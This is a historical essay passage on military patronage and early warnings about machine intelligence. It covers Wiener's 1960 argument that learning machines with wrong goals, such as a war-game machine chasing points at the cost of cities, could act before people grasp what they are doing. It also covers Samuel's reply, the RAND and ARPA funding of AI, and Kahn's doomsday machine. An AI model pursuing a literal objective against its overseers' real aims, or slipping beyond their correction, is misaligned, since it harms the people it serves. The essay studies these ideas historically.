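Wiener's work on random motion and signal analysis, which he used in the predictor, also dated from long before 1940. But he later recalled that in his pre-war work on circuits he had lacked a thorough understanding of how to feed a machine's output back into it. When an NDRC member visited him in the autumn of 1940, Wiener wanted to work on servos and showed no interest in prediction. He took up prediction because of the war, and began to think about purpose while trying to solve that problem.

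Wiener could quite possibly have arrived at these ideas without the war, since he had been in touch with physiologists since the early 1930s. Galison doesn't deny this. "As a historian, I would never say that something couldn't have happened otherwise," he told Najafi. He argued that the war had produced thousands of engineers who had worked with self-correcting devices and understood at once what Wiener was talking about. He also rejected the idea that people who use a concept take on everything in its past, though he thought that those who borrow from cybernetics should remember its military setting.

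### Who paid for the Macy conferences

After January 1943 Wiener had no NDRC contract and was free to discuss his ideas with civilians. Mindell thinks he then made the origins of cybernetics look more civilian than they were. Wiener named Leibniz, Pascal and Maxwell as its ancestors and hardly ever cited the engineers of the 1930s, though he had worked near several of them.

The funding also became civilian. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a private medical charity, sponsored the Macy conferences. Its connection with the subject began in May 1942, when Rosenblueth described his work with Wiener and Bigelow at a Macy meeting. The Rockefeller Foundation supported Wiener's early research on cybernetics, and Geoghegan (2012), in *The Cybernetic Apparatus*, describes how the foundation's programmes also helped spread it to linguistics and anthropology.

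Some ties to the war remained under private funding. Weaver, who had overseen Wiener's military contract, ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme in peacetime, as *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* points out. He was therefore well placed to support Wiener afterwards. The conferences also had a forerunner in the Teleological Society, which Wiener formed with von Neumann and the computer designer Howard Aiken. It met behind closed doors in 1945 because so much of its subject matter was war work.

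A more serious charge is that intelligence agencies secretly paid for the Macy conferences. The Central Intelligence Agency didn't exist until 1947, so it can't have paid for the first one in 1946. It could have contributed to later meetings through the Macy Foundation, but that remains a suspicion without evidence from the foundation's accounts or the agency's files. Even if the agency did contribute, its money could only have helped to spread cybernetics, because it came too late to influence a paper published in 1943.

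### A goal without understanding

The predictor project gave later warnings the idea of a machine that pursues a goal without understanding it. The machines that Turing and Good wrote about are dangerous because they are cleverer than people, whereas a target-seeking torpedo is dangerous without being clever at all. It steers towards whatever its sensors pick out, and would steer just as accurately towards the ship that fired it if that ship gave off the right signal.

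From the late 1940s Wiener built on this idea when he warned the public about automatic machines. Here military patronage influenced the mechanism he warned about as well as how he framed it, because an NDRC problem set him thinking about machines with goals. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the war. A thermostat beside a hot lamp will let the rest of the house go cold, because its goal is the temperature at one spot on the wall. Anyone can follow that example without regarding other people as enemies. The thermostat isn't bluffing either, so in Wiener's terms it is closer to the Augustinian devil than to the Manichaean one.

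The predictor itself would have made a good example of a machine given the wrong goal. Mindell notes that Wiener's theory let a designer choose any measure of success for the system to optimise. Wiener chose the average squared error, which was easy to calculate, but the gunners wanted hits. The 1943 paper shows no sign that he had drawn a general lesson from this. He and his co-authors discussed machines that miss their goals, but not the possibility that the goal itself could be wrong.

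## Norbert Wiener's warnings after he refused military work

Wiener published his best-known warnings about machines after he had publicly refused to help the armed forces. He had learned from earlier military work, but by then he had no wish to please the people who had paid for it. Good, by contrast, was on a defence payroll when he drafted his paper on ultraintelligence, so it is hard to separate what he had learned from the work from what his employers might have liked to read.

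### "A Scientist Rebels"

A scientist at an aircraft company asked Wiener for one of his wartime papers for work on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener (1947) acknowledged that scholars customarily share information with anyone who seriously wants it. But he wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing it was not always innocent. He did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of militarists.

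Wiener's refusal had little practical effect. A government organisation owned the paper, and Wiener told his correspondent he could request it there. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and said Wiener knew this. Fenwick thought Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than Wiener but better logic. Two years later Wiener published his wartime theory of prediction as a book that anyone could buy, including missile engineers.

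Wiener also stayed at MIT after giving up weapons work. Army, Navy and Air Force contracts largely funded its Research Laboratory of Electronics, where he had close colleagues. The acknowledgements in his papers could help show whether military money also paid for any of his own later research. A credit to a services contract would show that he had accepted some of that money while rejecting the military's aims.

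Wiener's refusal and his warnings came from the same decision. In an extract from *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that the founders of the new science were in an uncomfortable moral position, because they could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He thought that suppressing it would leave its development to the least responsible engineers, and that the best course was to explain it to the public and work in fields far from war, such as physiology. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described this as a move from the "greatest secrecy" to the "greatest publicity".

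### Wishes and masters

In 1949, the *New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on the coming machine age, but the editor rejected two drafts. In the second, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener predicted factories with almost no employees and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". He also retold old stories about magic wishes. He thought people with the power to get what they wish for are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently, and that machines would do what people asked rather than what they should have asked.

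The following year, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) discussed a review of *Cybernetics* by the French friar Dominique Dubarle, who had imagined a machine that would govern a country. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a small group of people would use it to control everyone else. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes Wiener's view that the danger comes "from what man makes of it". Wiener also warned that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided, but his main concern in 1950 was the people in charge.

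### The argument of 1960

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener was much more worried about the machines. He lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. People who believed this tended to conclude that they could always interfere with a machine and change its course.

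Wiener's main evidence against it was a programme that played checkers (draughts). Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described the programme in 1959 in "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers". It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. In one form of learning, it adjusted the weights based on experience.

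Wiener's 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* gives an example of how changing the weights a game-playing machine uses to score moves can change its play. The weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might start at 10, 3 and 2 and become 9, 4 and 4. If one move earns 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, and another earns 1, 1 and 3, the old weights give totals of 23 and 19, so the machine plays the first move. The new weights give 22 and 25, so it plays the second, even though its programmer never told it to prefer that move.

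Samuel reported that a computer needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to learn to play better than the person who wrote its programme. Wiener concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps not until long after it had finished.

This delay matters because people can correct a machine only if they know in time that it is going wrong. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Turing had suggested turning off the power at strategic moments, but Wiener's argument implies that people might not recognize those moments in time.

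The last part of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's goal, and here he returned to the stories he had used in 1949. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and an official then tells him that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Magic in these stories carries out requests literally, and Wiener thought machines would too. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want.

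Each of these problems would be manageable without the others. An owner can stop a machine with the wrong goal if it works slowly and predictably, and doesn't need to stop a fast one if its goal is right. The danger comes from a machine that has the wrong goal, finds unexpected ways to reach it, and gets there before anyone understands what is happening.

Unlike Turing and Good, Wiener didn't need to assume that machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they could outperform people at particular tasks without being more intelligent, and that even a slow machine could do harm if people learned of the problem too late. His example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner may go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he can't sell them.

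Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing than his argument about purpose. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that nobody can be completely both. He imagined clever Greek slaves who dominated their dull Roman masters. But a slave has wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine should. His argument about purpose works better without the comparison, because it applies even to a machine that obeys perfectly.

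### Winning on points

Wiener's most frightening example was nuclear war. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button, and that simpler automatic devices were probably already in use. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The techniques of war would also change before the lessons could be useful. The designers would therefore have to train it on war games, as officers are trained. If the rules for winning the game differed from what people wanted for their country, the machine might sacrifice the nation to achieve "a nominal victory on points".

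Wiener gave no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the rules award 3 points for each enemy base destroyed and subtract 1 for each base lost. A surprise attack would destroy 40 enemy bases, and the enemy's retaliation would destroy 30 bases and 15 cities at home. The attack scores 120 − 30 = 90 points because the rules don't count cities. Keeping the peace scores 0, so the machine recommends the attack. If someone then adds a penalty of 5 points for each city lost, the attack still scores 15. Peace scores higher only if the penalty is more than 6 points per city.

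More practice wouldn't correct the mistake. The checkers programme could improve its weights because there was no doubt about who had won a game. But in this war game, the value assigned to a city is part of the definition of winning, so a machine that played it a million times would only get better at collecting points. Samuel had described a harmless version of the same problem. If he reversed the sign of the term for pieces, the programme would try to lose them, and learning would only make it better at "give-away" checkers.

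In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener pointed out that a machine playing for victory would pursue it even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its designers had included survival in the definition of victory. Including survival would help, but the designers would also have to identify everything else that mattered and weight it correctly.

Wiener argued that in a push-button war there might be no time for a general to look at the plan. This is meant to answer the objection that a general would see that the plan was mad and reject it. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) described a similar warning by the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler that military computer systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment. Burck thought their case one-sided because it assumed that people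 would take the worst possible course. But he agreed that they had a valid point about decisions, and he reported that military experts were already studying the problem of speed.

### Where the parts came from

The military's influence differs from one part of this argument to another.

Wiener's idea of a goal-seeking machine came partly from his anti-aircraft work. By 1949 he had added the danger of a wrong goal, which he illustrated with "The Monkey's Paw", a story Jacobs published in 1902. He also used a murderous genie from the *Thousand and One Nights*, whose tales are centuries older. This part of the warning therefore predates military computing and was familiar to people with no connection to it.

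The point about delay is closer to the war work, since an anti-aircraft gunner can't correct his aim while the shell is in the air. But Wiener's example of a patient who can't stand comes from medicine, where he had his own contacts through Rosenblueth.

Samuel provided the evidence about learning. He worked for a private company and wrote in his 1959 paper that he had pursued the subject in his spare time. His work still had a military connection, because he completed his first checkers programme on the IBM 701, known as the Defense Calculator. But his evidence that a programme could beat its author at checkers holds regardless of who bought the first computers.

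For the idea that machines might come to dominate people, Wiener cited Samuel Butler, as Turing had done.

Wiener took the war-game example from the Cold War, writing when both superpowers had nuclear missiles and strategists at RAND and elsewhere were planning for their use. He also took examples from older wars. He wrote that Nelson beat the continental navies by exploiting their inexperience, and would have done worse if he had assumed they would always make the best possible move. Wiener used this to criticise von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player prepares for a perfect opponent. He thought the theory described neither good commanders nor real game-playing machines.

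Military work and planning thus clearly influenced the text, but its reasoning still works if the bottle factory replaces nuclear war as the example. Nuclear weapons raise the stakes and make it impossible to learn by trial and error, so there is good reason to worry about that use of machines in particular.

Wiener's warning didn't suit the armed forces' plans. They were spending heavily on automatic air defence and missiles, and he ended his article by attacking the "naive assumption" that the faster people put new powers to use, the better. The warning did serve their interests in one way, since no general wants a machine that would destroy his own country. A sensible air force could have used the article to decide what to check before buying such a machine. But Wiener had refused to advise the armed forces, and he gave this warning in public, where it could embarrass them.

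### Samuel's reply

Samuel objected to Wiener's use of his programme, replying in *Science* on 16 September 1960. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, except when it malfunctions, it outputs only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

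Samuel was right that his programme had no will, and this is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel. Wiener invited that answer with his talk of slaves and masters. But a machine without a will can still do harm by following instructions. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the broom keeps fetching water because the apprentice told it to and doesn't know how to tell it to stop.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "put in". Samuel had put in the rules of checkers, the features to score and the method of learning, but he had not worked out all the moves that would follow from them. Wiener answered in *God and Golem, Inc.* that if Samuel had foreseen all of the machine's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

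That answer isn't quite enough. A programmer can lose to his own programme simply because it carries out his rules faster and more accurately than he can. Samuel himself gave this explanation in an interview with Burck, saying that in a few seconds the machine made a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. But if he was right, a person can't check the analysis before the machine moves, which is all Wiener's point about speed requires.

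Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also support Wiener's argument. A machine instructed to win at checkers will tend to keep its pieces because this usually helps it win. In the war game, a machine might choose a surprise attack for the same reason. A historian could trace both choices back to the programmer, who might not have approved of them.

Wiener overrated Samuel's checkers programme. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he thought that with a little more work it might approach the level of a master. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta page by the researchers who later built a much stronger checkers programme, it never played as well as its publicity suggested, and its fame gave people the false impression that checkers was "solved". Wiener admitted that Samuel was no expert to begin with, and that Samuel beat the machine again after more practice. His argument still holds,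 because even a fairly weak programme had surprised the man who wrote it.

Samuel continued to make his case in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), writing that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1964 he expected programmes that would modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but he told Burck that people would remain in control because they would have to understand how to do these things before they could instruct a machine to do them.

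Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, though his own figures for cells and connections give at most about $1 trillion. In 1959 Samuel had set aside artificial neural networks as a distant prospect. The leading AI systems are now built from them and acquire abilities in training that their makers never specified and only partly understand, so Samuel's reassurance no longer covers the most important machines.

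Samuel also had a sponsor, IBM. When he was about to demonstrate the first checkers programme, the company's president, Thomas Watson, correctly predicted that it would raise IBM's share price by 15 points. A company selling computers had good reason to want the public to find them impressive but harmless. Anyone who dismisses a warning because of who paid its author would have to dismiss Samuel's reassurance too. His concessions about speed and brain-like machines are a better basis for judging his reply.

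### What a dissident can inherit

Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, calls cybernetics a by-product of the Second World War, and Galison traces it to a gunner's picture of his enemy. A critic could argue that Wiener kept this picture after he refused military work. He treated people as feedback devices and described war and business as competitions that resemble games. On this view, he shared the strategists' belief that the world was a contest between players, though he disagreed with them about how to play.

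Some of this is fair, since Wiener thought in terms of control and competition all his life and needed those terms to explain what a game-playing machine might do to a country. But he used the war-game example to warn against taking the strategists' picture too literally, because the disaster happens when somebody mistakes a score for what a nation wants. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that a machine can learn a game only if there is a clear test of success. Without one, the game becomes like the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs and the Queen keeps changing the rules.

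A better criticism is that Wiener wrote in his 1960 article as if a whole nation had a single purpose. He referred to the purpose "we really desire" and what "we actually wish for our country", whereas in 1950 he had asked who would control the machines. Strategists routinely treat a country as one player, and Wiener may have picked up the habit from them, though politicians and newspaper columnists have it too. The owner of an automatic factory and the workers it replaces want different things from it. A machine that did exactly what the owner wanted would pass Wiener's 1960 test and still bring about the cruelty he had predicted in 1949.

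This leaves his argument incomplete but doesn't make any step in it false. Giving a machine the right purpose is even harder when people disagree about what they want. Wiener did consider people. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* he called unemployment from automation a "very vital difficulty" of modern society. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was essentially one of "intellectual laziness".

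## RAND and ARPA: defence money for AI, its critics and nuclear strategy

Wiener refused military money, but most of the founders of artificial intelligence research accepted it. If that money encouraged fear of intelligent machines, the fear should be easiest to find where the money was most plentiful. Those places were the RAND Corporation, where the nuclear strategists worked, and the laboratories that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded.

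### What RAND and ARPA were

RAND grew out of a research project that the US Army Air Forces set up at the Douglas Aircraft Company at the end of the Second World War. It became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948, with the new US Air Force as its main client. According to an anniversary book by RAND (1996), the founders agreed that it should choose its own research topics as far as possible.

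The US government created ARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT and then worked for a military contractor.

Computer researchers could hardly avoid military money. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the military provided about 80% of all federal research and development funding in the 1950s. The National Science Foundation, the civilian alternative, made few grants for computing research. Haigh adds that spending on AI was small compared with spending on military computing projects such as SAGE.

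### From radar maps to theorems

Allen Newell joined RAND in 1950 and met Herbert Simon, a political scientist who consulted there, two years later. RAND had built a copy of an air-defence station to watch how Air Force crews handled simulated attacks. To give the crews radar pictures to respond to, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw made a calculating machine print a series of maps of the aircraft's positions. Simon later recalled that these maps helped convince him that a computer could handle symbols of any kind, not only numbers.

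The three men used this idea in the Logic Theorist, a programme that proved theorems in logic. It started from the statement to be proved and looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that matched it. If nothing matched, it looked for a simpler statement from which the first would follow, and tried to prove that instead. A ten-step proof with ten choices at each step has ten billion possible sequences, so the programme used rules of thumb to ignore most of them. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, and Haigh credits Shaw with fitting it into the machine's tiny memory.

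Here a military problem did contribute to an important idea in AI, much as Wiener's predictor contributed to his idea of purpose. But the idea that computers can manipulate symbols gives no reason to expect that people would lose control of them. Some of the field's early support was civilian. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name.

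### ARPA's loose terms

ARPA gave much larger sums. In 1963 it gave MIT about $2.2 million to start Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. The project absorbed the AI group led by Marvin Minsky, and ARPA later paid MIT about $3 million a year. John McCarthy, who had founded that group with Minsky, moved to Stanford in 1962 and built a laboratory there, also with ARPA's support. Haigh reports that ARPA was said to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at these two universities. By the 1970s, ARPA was also giving substantial sums to Newell and Simon's university, now Carnegie Mellon.

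ARPA relied on people it knew and required neither a formal competition nor a promise of specific results. Licklider funded MIT generously, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term.

Historians disagree about what the armed forces got in return. Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that ARPA drew AI into a hopeless attempt to seal the United States inside a bubble of high technology, and that military command and control shaped Licklider's vision of computing. *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022) makes a similar case about Stanford. McCarthy sometimes said the Pentagon's money came with "no strings attached", but Searson considers the projects at McCarthy's laboratory inseparable from the military-industrial complex, and notes that McCarthy defended the university's military ties when anti-war students attacked them.

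Haigh prefers to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Minsky thought defence funding did less damage to ideas than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. McCarthy, who grew up in a communist family, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT and became a critic of the field, wrote that if AI served the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master".

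The two views are partly compatible. ARPA could leave researchers alone and still decide which kind of AI would grow by choosing whom to support. Forman made a similar argument about physics. Because the funding terms were loose, however, it is unlikely that a sponsor dictated what Minsky or McCarthy said about the future. Congress tightened the terms in the early 1970s by barring ARPA from paying for work without a direct military purpose, but by then the laboratories had been making public predictions for years.

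### What the funded researchers predicted

Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. When he and Newell published the talk in 1958, they wrote that people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstripped them in intellectual power and speed. They thought it fortunate that the same research would help people understand their own minds, and didn't suggest that such machines might be dangerous.

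By 1960 Simon expected machines to be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". He imagined a workforce with fewer scientists and executives and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers". (A mahout drives an elephant.)

Minsky came closer to a warning. In a 1966 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that programmes able to improve themselves would start a rapid evolution, and that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Good had published a similar argument the year before. Minsky also raised the question of whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to", but did not pursue it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if computers got control, people might never get it back and would be lucky to become their pets, but he complained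 that the magazine had misquoted him. He had also advised on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a computer murders astronauts.

So at least one major recipient of ARPA's money knew of the idea that machines might take control and took it seriously enough to put it in print. He proposed no precautions and went on building intelligent machines.

One explanation for the optimism is financial. AI had few commercial products to sell, so its researchers depended on convincing rich sponsors that success was near. Forecasting thinking machines within ten years helped them do this, while warning that the machines would escape control would not have. But the researchers may also have believed what they said. In the dissertation *Technology as Historical Imaginary*, Daniel Kelly finds that Simon, McCarthy and Minsky were convinced that the public misunderstood their work, and that they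 responded by repeatedly speculating in public about its effects. Their forecasts covered medicine, economics and environmental politics, which went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to know.

The laboratories with the most military support made mainly hopeful forecasts. If military money had been producing warnings, one would expect them to have come from these laboratories. The money may have made later warnings somewhat more respectable, but Turing and Wiener were already giving theirs before ARPA existed.

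### Critics who worked with the same money

RAND also paid one of AI's fiercest critics. Paul Armer, who ran its computer science department, hired the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant for the summer of 1964. Dreyfus's report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", angered some of RAND's AI researchers and their allies, and Armer held it back for months before RAND issued it in December 1965.

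Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and concluded that gold would follow. In game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, he found quick success on simple tasks followed by disappointment on harder ones. He thought this happened because people don't solve problems by checking long lists of possibilities. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before counting out any moves, and Dreyfus saw no way to turn this kind of awareness into rules for a digital computer.

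Dreyfus doubted that intelligent machines were coming at all, so his criticism was not a warning about them. If he was right, Good's ultraintelligent machine was a fantasy, but Wiener's argument would still hold, because a factory doesn't need human intelligence to make too many bottles. Dreyfus's scepticism has proved a poor forecast. Machines now outperform people at chess and much else, although the most capable ones learn from examples, unlike the programs of explicit rules that he was mainly attacking.

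Joseph Weizenbaum criticised AI from inside an ARPA-funded project. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program he had written at MIT with support from Project MAC. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and rearranging what the user had typed. If a user said they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had felt that way. ELIZA understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was disturbed when people confided in it anyway.

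Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers could do them. He objected to speech recognition research partly because the armed forces wanted it and governments could use it for surveillance. He also took up Wiener's worry about understanding machines too late. He wrote that many large programmes were the work of so many people over so many years that nobody understood them any longer, yet institutions relied on their results. He was warning about a loss of control, but he expected it to come from people giving up their own judgment rather than from machines seizing power.

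The cases of these two critics show that people could receive defence money while holding very different opinions about AI, including that it was a waste of that money. But two cases can't show that the sponsors treated sceptics and enthusiasts equally. ARPA spent millions on building AI, while RAND paid Dreyfus a consultant's fee and then hesitated to publish his work.

### Armer's attitudes and RAND's forecasters

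RAND's staff also wrote about the future of intelligent machines. Armer's paper "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" is one of the earliest examples. The bibliography that Ptak reproduces dates it to 30 September 1960, and the trade magazine *Datamation* printed a version in March 1963. Armer wanted to make opinion more favourable to AI research. He suggested treating intelligence as a scale with many dimensions, on which machines already had a place, however low. On that view, it makes little sense to argue about whether machines can "really" think. Like Turing, he regarded hostility to the idea as an obstacle to research, but he did not repeat Turing's remark about machines taking control.

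Automation was the social problem that concerned Armer. In his *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology* (1965), he rejected remedies that would reduce society's total production and complained that too few scientists worked in the public sector to keep up with change in private industry.

In September 1964, Gordon and Helmer (1964) published a much larger study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They asked experts what would happen over the next fifty years in science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people and 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. The study used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to collect expert opinion without a meeting. The experts answered questionnaires separately, then saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. Those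 who still disagreed with the majority had to give reasons. There were four rounds, about two months apart.

The experts on the automation panel gave a median date of 1990 for a machine that would understand printed IQ tests and score above 150. The middle half of their answers ran from 1984 to 2000. The published charts also gave dates for anti-gravity, military bases on the Moon and the use of telepathy.

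In this study, experts on both the science and automation panels suggested that computers might become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the second questionnaires included a question about when this would happen. The science panel's consensus appears to have been that it would not happen within fifty years, if ever. At least a quarter of the automation panel answered "never".

For the next round, Gordon and Helmer replaced the automation panel's question with the one about IQ tests. They presented the change as a way to remove ambiguity, and the answers did move closer together. The median was 1995 in the third round and 1990 in the fourth, and the range of the middle half shrank from 40 years to 16. But the old question, about the most significant intelligence on earth, concerned humanity's position, which Turing and Good had worried about. The new question left this out, because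 a machine can get a high score on a test and have no power over anyone.

They reprinted the earlier questionnaires in an appendix, so the omission wasn't deliberate concealment, and it doesn't seem to have mattered much to them. In the main text they named four dangers that called for action: another major war, unfair distribution of plentiful resources, social upheaval from automation, and misuse of genetic engineering. They feared that automation would leave work for only the ablest people, and that most of the population might become "economically useless". They also listed the idea of computers as "colleagues", rather than servants or slaves, among those that had surprised them.

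Elsewhere, the study reflects its sponsor's concerns. Gordon and Helmer went through the civilian forecasts looking for military uses. They noted that cheap oral contraceptives could be secretly added to an enemy's water supply, and that automatic decision-making in industry and national planning, which the panel expected by 1979, could help direct combat. They listed this last use without comment, though Wiener had warned about using machines this way four years earlier.

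Even so, the study is poor evidence of what the Air Force wanted people to think about AI. RAND reproduced papers in this series as a courtesy to its staff, with a notice that the views were the authors' own. Armer's and Dreyfus's papers belonged to the same series.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

The physicist and strategist Herman Kahn imagined the best-known dangerous computer in RAND's history. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he described a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would be deep underground, connected to a computer that received signals from sensors across the United States. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, it would set off the device.

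Kahn used this doomsday machine to test ideas about deterrence and did not want anyone to build it. A good deterrent, he wrote, should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine did very well on the first few criteria. No enemy could hope that an American president would lose his nerve, because the president would have no decision to make. But it failed on control, since a single mistake would kill everybody. Kahn then pointed out that people who found the machine horrifying supported real policies that resembled it, because those policies relied on the threat of a war that would destroy both sides.

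To illustrate his objection with a hypothetical figure, if the chance of a false alarm were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 5%. The world had about three billion people in 1960, so even that small risk would amount to an average of three million deaths a year, and the machine would have to prevent a great deal of war to be worth it.

In both Kahn's example and Wiener's, a computer carries out its instructions so quickly and literally that nobody can correct a mistake. But Wiener's machine learns and finds a way of winning that its designers didn't foresee, while Kahn's doesn't learn or plan and does exactly what its designers intended. They removed human control on purpose, because an enemy would not believe a threat that somebody could cancel. The doomsday machine is therefore a warning against handing a terrible decision to an automatic system,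 and has nothing to do with machines becoming more capable than people.

Neither Kahn's book nor the papers by Armer and by Gordon and Helmer contain a warning that machines would take control. RAND produced thousands of other documents, some of them secret, so such a warning may exist. But it can't have been a major theme if it is missing from the works most likely to include it. Anyone who traces AI risk thought to RAND therefore has to rely on something other than this warning.

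### Methods for studying catastrophe

RAND had much more influence on how people study disasters that have never happened. The 1977 paper *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* gives RAND and the engineering company TRW much of the credit for starting futures research as a field. Four of RAND's habits are now common in discussions of AI risk.

One method is writing scenarios, step-by-step stories about how a crisis might develop. Time's essay *The Futurists* already associated the method with Kahn in the 1960s. A scenario can reveal a problem nobody had noticed, but its detail also makes it seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

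The second is the systematic collection of expert forecasts. Helmer and Gordon warned that their samples were small and their questions often ambiguous, and they defended the method mainly by arguing that planners would otherwise rely on casual guesses. In *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), Helmer said he was less interested in making forecasts than in how forecasts shape the future of society. The weakness of Delphi is that experts can agree and still be wrong. In the 1964 study, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width when the experts answered again, although they had learned little except what the others thought.

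The third is game theory, which von Neumann had founded before he became a consultant to RAND. In 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual way to describe an arms race. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards powerful AI or to wait. If both wait, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Whatever the other does, each country gains a point by racing, so both race and end up worse off than if both had waited. Good's late remark about lemmings and international competition follows this pattern.

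But the conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose that whoever wins the race loses control of the machine and everyone suffers, so that any race gives both countries 0. A country then has no reason to race, because it gets 3 if both wait and can never gain by moving first. Game theory doesn't determine which set of numbers is right, so people who accept it can reach opposite conclusions about AI, depending on whether they expect the winner to stay in control.

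The last habit is comparing terrible outcomes calmly. Kahn printed a table of "tragic but distinguishable" results of a nuclear war, from 2 million American deaths with economic recovery in one year to 160 million with recovery in a hundred. The mathematician James Newman, reviewing the book for *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Newman was right that such a table can make a war seem manageable, and Kahn's recovery times were guesses presented as estimates. But the distinction is reasonable, because someone who refuses to compare 2 million deaths with 160 million has no way to choose between policies that lead to one or the other. Writers on AI risk make the same kind of distinction between disasters that humanity could recover from and those it couldn't.

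These methods affect how people frame a warning more than the mechanism it describes. They influence which cases people discuss, how they express uncertainty and how coolly they write about death. Turing, Good and Wiener reached their conclusions without surveys of experts or detailed scenarios, and Wiener attacked game theory as a guide to war.

### RAND's return to AI

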